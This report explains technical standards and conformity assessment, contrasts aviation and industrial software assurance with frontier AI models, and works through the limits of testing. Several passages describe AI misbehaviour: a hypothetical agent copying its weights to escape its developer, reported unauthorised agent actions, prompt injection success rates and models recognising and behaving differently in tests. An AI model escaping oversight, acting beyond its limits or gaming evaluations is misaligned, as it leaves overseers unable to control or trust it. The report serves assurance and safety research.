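# Technical standards for frontier AI risks, and how they differ from conventional software assurance

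## What are technical standards, and which AI risks are at issue?

A technical standard is a document that specifies how to make, run, measure or describe something, so that many people can do it the same way. Engineers follow standards for water pipes, electrical plugs and aircraft, and companies that store other people's data follow standards for information security. Governments and developers now want standards for the most capable AI systems too. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is responsible for helping industry develop them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and was previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs federal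 agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".

Standards bodies take their definition of "standard" from Guide 2, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish together. The two bodies confirmed the guide, ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2004), in February 2026. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, repeats the definition of a standard as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", which gives rules, guidelines or characteristics that people can apply repeatedly to an activity or its results. A company's own safety policy doesn't meet this definition, however good it may be, because no wider group agreed on it and no recognised body approved it. A note to the definition adds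 that standards should rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. There may be only a few months of experience with a new AI model, compared with generations of experience in making pipes.

### Four kinds of standard

Vocabulary standards only set out what words mean. ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), for example, defines terms such as "audit" and "certification" and sets no requirements for any product. Management system standards cover how an organisation runs its processes. ISO 27001, on information security, is a common one.

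Test method standards and product performance standards often appear together. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, illustrates both with a water pipe. The performance requirement is the pressure the pipe must withstand, and the test method is the procedure for checking whether a sample withstands it. A manufacturer may use any material and process that meet the requirement. Carnahan and Phelps contrast this with a design standard, which might require copper of a given gauge, ruling out stainless steel even if it would hold the pressure just as well. They advise writers of standards to specify performance where possible, to avoid blocking new designs.

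That advice only works if somebody knows how to measure the performance that matters. The primer also warns about scope, using a coffee pot as an example. A standard for the cord alone cannot give confidence that the pot is electrically safe, because the heating element can fail as well. Similarly, an AI developer can hold a valid ISO 27001 certificate for its security processes and still release a model that helps an attacker break into somebody else's network. The certificate covers how the organisation handles information, so it is not evidence of what the model will do for its users.

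### Conformity assessment

A standard provides assurance only when someone shows that a product or organisation meets it. ISO/IEC call this conformity assessment, the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Usually, an assessor first tests, inspects or audits the product or organisation, and a reviewer then decides whether the results demonstrate conformity. If they do, someone issues a formal statement, which ISO/IEC call an attestation. If the statement has to stay valid over time, the assessor repeats some of the checks, which is called surveillance.

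The name of the attestation depends on who makes it. A supplier attesting to its own product makes a declaration. Certification is an attestation about the product by a body independent of both the supplier and the users. In accreditation, an independent body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial enough for its work. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies attest their own compliance with the standard that applies to them, although in some systems staff from similar bodies assess one another.

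Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an outside consultant who acts on behalf of a company and under its control still counts as the company assessing itself. An AI developer that hires an evaluator and keeps control of the work has therefore not obtained a third-party assessment. Under the same vocabulary, a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself.

In a presentation on secure software, NIST described self-declaration as by far the most common practice for products on the world market. According to Carnahan and Phelps, people generally use it when a product that falls short would do little harm, when suitable penalties exist for selling a bad product, or when bad products can be taken off the market. For children's products, the US regulator asks for independent testing. The most capable AI models fit the first condition badly, and some cannot meet the last. Developers of "open-weight"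 models publish the weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's output, for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can then run and modify such a model outside the developer's control. Once thousands of people have copied the file, nobody can recall it the way a car maker can recall a car.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

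Most standards are voluntary when they first appear, and they acquire force by one of several routes:

- Lawmakers and regulators can cite a standard, as the US workplace safety agency OSHA does when it requires the testing laboratories it recognises to comply with two ISO/IEC standards.
- Buyers can make it a condition of purchase, and NIST reports an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI at the procurement stage.
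- Insurers can ask whether a company follows it and charge a lower premium if so.
- Courts can treat it as a measure of reasonable care when they decide whether a company was negligent.

Voluntary standards can gain legal weight through the courts without a decision by a legislature. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agencies stated that the document is not legal guidance. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, published by National Law Review, nevertheless predicts that it will become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and that its definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.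 This is a forecast by lawyers who advise on such matters, not a court ruling, but it fits the way standards of care usually develop.

### Frontier AI and its three gravest risks

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies one year may no longer qualify the next. Bengio and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. If that holds, anyone will be able to download a capability fairly soon after a company develops it behind its own protections.

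Cyber misuse is the use of a model to attack computer systems. Suppose a criminal group has no skilled programmer. It gives a model the code of a file-transfer program that many hospitals run, has the model find an unknown flaw and write the attack, and then demands a ransom for the patient records. Bengio and colleagues observe that this is a difficult problem for developers because the coding ability behind such attacks is also what honest customers pay for.

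Biological misuse is the use of a model to help create or spread a biological weapon. For example, a graduate with some laboratory training might want to grow a dangerous virus but keep failing at the practical steps. A capable model might explain why a particular experiment went wrong, which textbooks do not. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models with stronger protections because their tests before release could not rule out that the models would help someone make such a weapon.

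Loss of control is a risk that comes from the AI system rather than its user. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. For example, an agent might copy its own weights to an outside server during a test and keep running there, where its developer can neither monitor it nor switch it off.

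The sources on this subject report no complete loss of control, but they do report smaller failures. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of agents' unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, among them the AI platform Hugging Face and the Australian government's Medicare portal. He writes that in Anthropic's incidents, the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. His own higher tally of more than 80 is harder to rely on, since he sells security products and set the counting rules himself.

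The three US agencies use a narrower term, "SI control incident", for when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's means of oversight. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. Because the actions must be uninstructed, the definition excludes cases where an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a web page, which the agencies count as an instruction. The TechRadar writer calls this a blind spot, and it does make little difference to the owner of a wrecked database who or what gave the order. The distinction is still useful for drafting standards, because misuse calls for checks on users and what they feed into the model, whereas loss of control calls for limits on the agent itself, even when everyone around it has honest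 intentions.

### Uplift, thresholds, safeguards and residual risk

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm, compared with the other tools available. As an invented example, if the graduate with the virus would succeed once in a thousand attempts with a search engine and once in a hundred with the model, the relative uplift is tenfold and the absolute uplift is 0.9 percentage points. A standard that limited uplift would have to specify which measure it used.

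A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must apply stronger protections. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies describing their tests and the protections they intend to add as models improve. These protections, called safeguards, are measures to keep people from using a dangerous capability to cause harm. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, run a second program that screens its answers, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Each of these sometimes fails, so developers use several together, a strategy known as defence in depth.

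The risk that remains after all of this is called residual risk, and for current models it is not small. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries at a model could get past its defences about half the time using prompt injection (inputs designed to circumvent safeguards). If the tries were independent, a success rate of about 7% per try would produce that result. A safeguard can therefore look strong in a test that allows one attempt and weak in a test that allows ten, so a test method for safeguards would need to fix the number of attempts before different developers' results could be compared.

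### Standards, incentives and evidence

Somebody also has to decide how much residual risk is acceptable. That decision is central to the scheme that the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published in June 2025 in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*. Brundage argues that governing frontier AI requires standards for safety and security, incentives for the leading developers to follow them, and evidence that they do. He uses "standard" to mean a detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough".

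Brundage adds that such standards need not be technical standards in the usual sense. People could agree on good practice even on matters that may be too hard to state precisely enough for a standards body to codify. His examples are the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Union's AI Act called for, and the best practices of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Conversely, he complains that many technical standards today are behind a paywall, where few people read them or care about them. This is a fair warning against treating a document's formal status as a sign of its quality, though an informal code may lack the formal process's procedure for reaching agreement and revising the text.

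On incentives, Brundage would prefer a US federal law with fines for violators, but he also wants pressure from others, including insurers, investors and government buyers, so that no single interest can capture the system. He names three sources of evidence: what companies disclose, what independent outsiders find, and what employees can report under whistleblower protection. Employee reports have no counterpart in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, which covers only deliberate assessments. Evidence may currently be the weakest part of the scheme. In a later paper on frontier AI auditing, Brundage (2026) and his co-authors conclude that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate or whether their practices meet the relevant standards. Brundage does not present the scheme as complete. It leaves out, for example, the technical work of making models safe and the resilience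 of society when something goes wrong.

Software companies already have established practices for all three parts. Software assurance covers the methods that give justified confidence that a program does what its makers specified and resists attack. NIST has begun to doubt how far these practices carry over to AI. In a summary of a workshop with more than 400 participants, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST said that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. An AI system can be technically secure and still do harm through a wrong answer, an unsafe decision or an unintended action. The remaining questions are why existing software assurance methods are not enough for frontier models, and whether anyone can write standards that would do better.

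## How does conventional software assurance work?

Software assurance has two branches. Safety standards deal with harm a system may do to its surroundings, such as an autopilot pitching an aircraft into the ground. Security standards deal with harm the surroundings may do to the system, such as a thief copying a company's customer records. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes this distinction as the classical usage among engineers of critical systems, and notes that AI developers use "safety" for a much wider range of harms.

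IEC 61508 is the general safety standard for systems with electrical or electronic parts, including their software. Engineers apply it to systems such as emergency shutdown systems and railway signalling, and other committees have adapted it to particular industries. The version for cars is ISO 26262. Under this standard, a car maker grades each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could arise, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The combined grade determines how strict the development work must be, from level A up to level D. Aviation has a separate standard, DO-178, which the industry body RTCA first published in 1981. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* lists DO-178C, from 2011, as the current version.

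SOC 2, a type of security audit report, overlaps heavily with ISO/IEC 27001. Accountants write it using criteria from their US professional institute. The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, apply to products. The maker of a smart card, for instance, lists the threats the card should withstand and the functions that counter them, and a laboratory then examines one specific version of the card. Seven "evaluation assurance levels" describe the depth of the examination, so a higher level means more scrutiny but not necessarily more protection. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework lists practices for developers, such as guarding source code against tampering and fixing flaws after release, but doesn't specify how secure the finished program has to be.

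### An aircraft function, from hazard to test

Suppose an aircraft maker wants software to raise the ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift after landing so that the brakes can grip. (This invented example is much simpler than a real system.) Before thinking about code, the engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft if the spoilers rose at the wrong moment. They conclude that an aircraft on its final approach would drop out of the air. That makes the failure "catastrophic", which Sassofia (2023), an aviation training firm, defines as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

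DO-178C has five software levels, based on how severe the effects of a failure could be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The spoiler software is therefore level A, and its developers have to meet the strictest set of objectives.

Engineers then write the requirements. One safety requirement is that the spoilers must never rise in flight. A more detailed requirement for the software might be to raise them when the pilot has armed them and either the left or the right main wheels carry weight. Engineers break this down further, for example by defining how much load counts as "weight", until a programmer can turn each requirement into a few lines of code.

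Testers write their tests from the requirements, not the code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide to the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, explains why. A tester who works from the code tends to assume that whatever the code does is correct, and has no way to notice a requirement that the programmer forgot.

The developers keep records that link each requirement to its code and its tests, in both directions, a practice called traceability. These records show whether any requirement lacks a test. The developers also measure which parts of the code ran during the tests and investigate any part that did not. For example, a programmer may have left in a shortcut that raises the spoilers during maintenance, which no requirement mentions. The developers then have to write the missing requirement and test it,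 or remove the shortcut.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepts this evidence under its advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The circular describes DO-178C as one acceptable way to comply with the law and allows others, but a developer who chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. The FAA never certifies the spoiler software by itself, since a program's safety depends on what it is connected to. As Bloomfield and Rushby note, the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and it looks at software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

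### Four tests instead of eight

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is one of the rules used to decide whether level A software has been tested enough. A "decision" is an expression in the code that comes out true or false, and its "conditions" are the individual true-or-false parts. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome of the decision independently of the others.

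The spoiler requirement gives the decision "A and (B or C)". A means that the pilot has armed the spoilers, B that the left wheels carry weight, and C that the right wheels do. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: armed | B: left wheels | C: right wheels | Spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
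| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A but have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. The same holds for B in tests 1 and 3, and for C in tests 3 and 4.

A decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ for every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues found decisions with more than 36 conditions in real airborne software. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years at 100 tests per second, whereas MC/DC might need only 37 tests. Lower software levels have weaker rules. At level B, each decision must come out both true and false at least once. At level C, every statement must run at least once, so the tests can miss an "and" typed in place of an "or".

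MC/DC can miss mistakes too. Suppose the programmer wrote code that raises the spoilers when exactly one side's wheels carry weight. All four tests would pass, but the spoilers would stay down in an ordinary landing with both sets of wheels on the runway. A tester working from the requirement would almost certainly test that landing. MC/DC measures how thoroughly tests based on the requirements exercise the code, and doesn't replace them.

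A worse problem lies in the requirement itself, and no test of this code would reveal it. Pilots arm the spoilers before landing. If the sensor on the left wheels then sticks and falsely indicates weight, the spoilers rise in flight, as the requirement specifies. This breaks a basic rule of civil aviation, that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. The engineers could require weight on both sides, but then the spoilers would come up late when a crosswind makes the aircraft touch down on one side first. They have to resolve this by reasoning about aircraft, weather and pilots.

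According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify software against its requirements. They attribute the failures to the requirements, and give the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an egregious example. The engineers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor measuring airflow angle. A small study of other industries found a similar but weaker pattern. IEC (2022) summarises the study, in which the UK's Health and Safety Executive analysed 34 control-system incidents, mostly in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of them, and design and implementation in 15%.

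### Integrity levels, and why nobody measures the failure rate

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how reliably they must work. In an example from IEC's overview, a valve has to open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, because otherwise the vessel could burst. Engineers work out how often the vessel would burst without the valve and how often society would tolerate it. The ratio between the two is the risk reduction that the safety function must provide, after allowing for any other protection. The result falls into one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists the bands, with one column for functions that act only occasionally and another for those in frequent or constant use:

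| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | one per 100,000 to one per million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | one per million to one per 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | one per 10 million to one per 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | one per 100 million to one per billion hours |

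If a fatal accident would otherwise happen about once in 10 years, a SIL 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 brings that down to about once in 800 years. The valve in the example needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 150, which puts it in SIL 2. For a system in continuous or frequent use, the UK regulator HSE does not accept claims of fewer than one dangerous failure per billion hours, however good the design.

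For hardware, these figures are partly measurements. A spring corrodes or a relay wears out at random, so a manufacturer can test a large batch and count the failures. IEC calls these random hardware failures. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when some combination of inputs reaches a mistake that was there from the start, and every copy of the program contains the same mistake. IEC classes these as systematic failures, along with those caused by bad specifications and human error in maintenance. Installing a second computer with the same program therefore protects against a broken circuit but not against a bug.

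The draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets a manufacturer that has met all the standard's requirements claim to have reached the target failure rate. The requirements for avoiding systematic failures are based on industry experience and judgement. The failure rate given for a SIL 3 software function is therefore a target, and the evidence for it is mostly records showing that people did the required work.

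Aviation takes the same approach for the same reason. For the gravest failures, Bloomfield and Rushby cite a probability of less than one in a billion per hour, and a billion hours is more than 100,000 years, far too long to test a program before delivery. Hayhurst and colleagues add that statistical quality methods work well for physical devices but don't carry over to software. So the FAA looks at whether the developer met a list of objectives, such as tests for every requirement and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for every decision. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes a similar choice for some cabin safety equipment. Evacuations vary too much to calculate the probabilities, so the agency requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability.

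The case for process objectives rests mainly on aviation's safety record. That record is impressive, but it also reflects trained pilots, backup systems and accident investigations, so we can't tell from it how much any one objective contributes. The objectives are also expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes a survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. Such a standard is affordable for an aircraft type that flies for decades, but much less so for a program that its makers replace within months.

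The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the third as expected in early 2027. The 2025 draft requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but leaves the protective measures to security standards. It also sorts "artificial intelligence" software into three classes. The standard would apply to two of them, one of which would also have to meet extra requirements from another document.

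### A security audit, from scope to signature

Suppose a company runs payroll for other firms from the cloud, and a customer asks for a SOC 2 report to find out whether its employees' bank details are safe. The payroll company first sets the scope by describing the system, including the servers, staff and suppliers involved, and choosing which of five categories the audit will cover. Security is compulsory, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. The auditor doesn't examine any product the company leaves out of the description.

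The company also lists its controls, which are the measures it takes to satisfy the criteria. For example, when someone leaves the company, managers might have to close that person's account within one working day. In a "type 1" audit, the accountants check whether the controls are well designed on a given date. In a more demanding "type 2" audit, they also check whether people followed the controls over a period, often six to twelve months.

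To check the leavers' accounts, the auditor could list everyone who left that year, say 180 people, pick 25 at random, and compare each person's leaving date with the date their account closed. This takes much less work than checking everyone, but if nine of the 180 accounts closed late, the sample would miss all nine about a quarter of the time.

The auditor lists any late closures in the report and decides whether they are serious enough to affect the conclusion. The accounting firm then signs an opinion that the company's description is fair and that the controls were suitably designed and worked effectively during the period, giving reasonable assurance that the company kept its commitments to customers. The opinion covers only that past period and is not a finding that the payroll program has no flaws. The auditor may never have read any of the program's code, whereas a DO-178C assessor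 can trace a requirement to the line of code that implements it.

An ISO/IEC 27001 audit uses similar sampling but results in a certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly surveillance visits. The company assesses its own risks and explains which of the 93 controls in the standard's annex it uses and why it leaves out the rest. Its managers also decide how much residual risk to accept. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore have very different levels of protection, and a customer who wants to compare them needs more information than the certificate provides.

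### Six assumptions

The safety and security methods rely on much the same assumptions about software, several of which fail for frontier models. They hold for ordinary software to varying degrees:

1. *A specification exists.* Someone has written down what the software should do, so a tester can tell a right result from a wrong one. This is true of spoiler software and often only half true of an office program, whose makers may settle its behaviour as they go along. And as the 737 MAX shows, a detailed specification can still be wrong.

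2. *People can inspect the parts.* Reviewers can read source code and work out what each line is for. This holds well for code that a company writes itself, and less well for the libraries it takes from others, which it could read but usually doesn't. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, complicate matters further. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests which run every source statement might run only 75% of the resulting machine statements, or fewer. At level A, developers have to do extra checks if the compiler produces instructions that they can't trace to the source.

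3. *Tests represent use.* Spoiler software has a handful of inputs, and trained pilots operate it under known conditions. A web browser has to cope with anything that anyone puts on a web page. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that people adapt to a system and find uses for it that the designers never imagined. Developers of consumer software partly make up for this by fixing bugs after release, which is acceptable when a bug costs somebody an afternoon.

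4. *Changes are bounded.* When developers modify approved aircraft software, the FAA expects them to analyse what the change affects and to repeat the verification that this calls for. That works if the effects of a change stay within parts that engineers can identify. They often do, but changes after commissioning were still the primary cause in 20% of the 34 incidents that the UK regulator studied. IEC (2026) has added requirements to the new edition's software part on regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to see whether a change broke something. Cloud companies may change their software many times a day, so their auditors generally check how the company approves changes and sample a few of them.

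5. *Harm comes from a failure or an outside attacker.* Safety engineers look for failures, and the aviation definition of an outside "event" that Sassofia gives explicitly leaves out sabotage. Security engineers look for attackers, including employees who turn against the company. Neither group usually asks whether a paying customer will use a properly working product to hurt somebody else. For most software this is reasonable, since a payroll program is of little use as a weapon. It is less so for tools that probe networks for weaknesses, which both defenders and criminals buy.

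6. *The system doesn't react to being tested.* An ordinary program has no idea whether an input comes from a tester or a customer, so its behaviour in the test is fair evidence of its behaviour in use. The best-known exception is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and cut pollution only then. US regulators exposed this in 2015. The software did not develop the trick by itself, though. Engineers had written it deliberately, which means that somebody with access to the source code could have found it.

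## Why can a frontier model not be assured like ordinary software?

Frontier models are hard to assure mostly because of how they are built. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but nobody writes the part of a frontier model that determines its answers. Developers start with a network of billions of numerical weights, set more or less at random. A training program has the network predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents and, after each batch, adjusts the weights to improve its predictions slightly. Further training rewards answers that human raters or automatic checks approve of. The result is a large file of numbers and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's input.

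### Requirements, weights and code coverage

The engineers who designed the ground spoilers could write down when the panels should rise. A frontier model has to respond to any input, so nobody can list the right responses in advance. If a user pastes in a lease and asks whether to sign it, two good lawyers might give different advice, and a tester would need a third lawyer to grade the model's answer. Developers publish long documents about how their models should behave, but testers have to interpret them case by case.

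Prohibitions are easier to specify. An expert can usually tell whether an answer contains a working recipe for a nerve agent. The judgment is harder when a user asks how to purify an industrial chemical and that purification happens to be one step of the recipe. Whether the answer is acceptable then depends on what the user already knows and intends, which may not be clear from the text.

Bloomfield and Rushby break the traditional safety process into eight steps. The first five, from describing the system's surroundings to checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, assume that engineers know what the system is for. A foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build into their own products, has no single purpose, so those companies would have to do this work. The next two steps are to specify how the system works and verify that it meets its safety requirements.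 Verification relies largely on understanding how the system works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible when the system has learned its behaviour from data.

Code coverage doesn't help either. The program that runs a model performs much the same multiplications for every prompt. A single test with the prompt "hello" might run nearly all of its statements, and the program contains few decisions for MC/DC to check. The tester would still learn almost nothing, because the difference between a soup recipe and a nerve agent recipe comes from the weights. No one can trace a requirement such as "decline to help with weapons" to particular weights, so the traceability that DO-178C requires can't be achieved.

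Researchers can see some of what happens inside a model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) mentions work that found internal signals in one of Meta's Llama models showing whether it was processing a test or a real conversation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. These results are useful, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and in the second case they had trained the model to behave that way. Accounting for everything else that the weights do is much harder.

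### Capabilities that nobody designed

Every function in a payroll program is there because somebody wrote it, even if nobody documented it, like the maintenance shortcut in the spoiler software. Training a frontier model, by contrast, produces abilities that nobody listed beforehand. A model predicts the next line of a laboratory manual better if it has some grasp of chemistry, and predicts code better if it has some grasp of how programs break. Developers therefore have to run experiments to find out what the finished model can do.

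One example is the ability to recognise tests, which no developer would have asked for. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that the rate at which the model said it was aware of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Similar reasoning appeared in OpenAI's o3 during training meant only to make the model more capable.

A test that finds no sign of a capability doesn't prove that the model lacks it, since asking in another way might reveal it. Li and colleagues compared models' ability to recognise tests and found that questions chosen because they worked well with one model could do little better than chance with another. A standard for capability tests would therefore have to cover both which questions testers ask and how much effort they put into eliciting a capability.

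### Changes and repairs after release

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model (trains it a little further) on its letters to patients. The clinic only wants to change the model's tone, but the extra training can alter how the whole network processes text, including requests it previously refused. The model file doesn't store tone and refusals separately. The clinic can rerun the developer's safety tests, if the developer shares them, but unlike engineers who modify aircraft software, it can't work out which tests it can safely skip.

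A company can change what a model does without changing its weights, by giving it different standing instructions or connecting it to tools. A model that can only give bad advice about a database is a nuisance, but one with access to the database can act on that advice. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a program's reliability can only be defined for a particular environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict how reliable it would be in another. This problem is worse for frontier models, mainly because people use them in so many environments, often ones the developer doesn't know about.

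Repairs to a model are also less complete. A common flaw in conventional programs is accepting more text than fits in the memory set aside for it. A programmer can fix one instance by checking the length, and a company can prevent nearly all of them by switching to a programming language that does the check automatically. Suppose a developer discovers that a model will give dangerous instructions if the user asks for them as a poem. The developer adds examples of such requests, with refusals, to the training data. The model will then probably refuse to give the instructions as a poem, and perhaps as song lyrics, but it may still comply if the user asks for a stage play or writes in a less common language. Nobody can work out from the model's weights which requests the correction covers.

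In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) describe safeguards built this way as insufficient and brittle. Bloomfield and Rushby compare fixing a model by adjusting the same model to a fox guarding the henhouse. Fixes to conventional software aren't fully dependable either. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable this can make the program. They think the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure.

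### How much a clean test result shows

If engineers can't reason from a model's design, they have to rely on testing, and there is a mathematical limit to what testing can show. Suppose a program fails on each input with probability *p*, independently of the other inputs. The probability that it gets through *n* inputs without failing is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

After *n* clean results, *p* may be zero, or it may be larger and the tester lucky. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

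(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would therefore have to run it for about three billion hours (about 340,000 years) without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used the same model of failures for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission. They calculated that a tester would wait on average more than 1.1 million years for a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. The target of one failure per billion hours is reasonable because, according to an estimate cited by Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still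 have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

The arithmetic for a chatbot looks less hopeless at first. If a developer tries 10,000 prompts and gets no harmful answers, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000. With a million queries a day, the result is consistent with up to 300 harmful answers every day. Better guarantees need more tests:

| Claim at 95% confidence: fewer failures than | Clean, independent trials needed |
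|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 a day, at a million queries a day | about 3 million |
| 1 a year, at a million queries a day | about 1.1 billion |
| 1 in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours |

A developer with enough computers can run three million prompts. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers can in theory measure very high reliability if a system receives inputs rarely and they can test it much faster than people use it. They add that somebody also has to decide whether each output is right, which may take longer than producing it. This is a serious obstacle for a language model. If the grader, human or automatic, misses half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

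The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 10,000 prompts are 100 questions, each worded 100 ways, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a question. The tester has then effectively run only 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3% rather than 0.03%.

Finding and fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a military-style command and control system from its 40th to its 130th failure. Total testing time increased almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later fixes remove rarer ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

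### When somebody chooses the inputs

The 3/*n* bound also requires the test inputs to be a fair sample of the inputs in real use. This condition does not hold against an attacker. Suppose one ordinary query in a billion contains a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards. At a million queries a day, honest users would come across it about once every three years, and a million random test prompts would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every request, so the failure rate for that attacker is 100%. If the attacker posts the phrase online, other people can do the same.

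More random prompts wouldn't solve this, because the bound describes an average over ordinary use and the attacker isn't an ordinary user. Developers therefore also hire people to attack the model, which is called red-teaming. This gives much better evidence about attackers than random prompts do, but it has no equivalent of the 3/*n* bound. If a red team finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on the team's skill and time compared with those of everyone who will attack the model after release.

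Browser makers have the same problem. They isolate the parts that handle untrusted pages, review the code and remove whole classes of flaw, rather than rely on failure statistics. AI developers can isolate a model too, but the other two methods need code that people can read.

### Models that recognise tests

Test results are also a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently in tests. Li and colleagues gave 12 models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models. Because the researchers asked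 the question directly, the scores measure how well models can tell tests from real use, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

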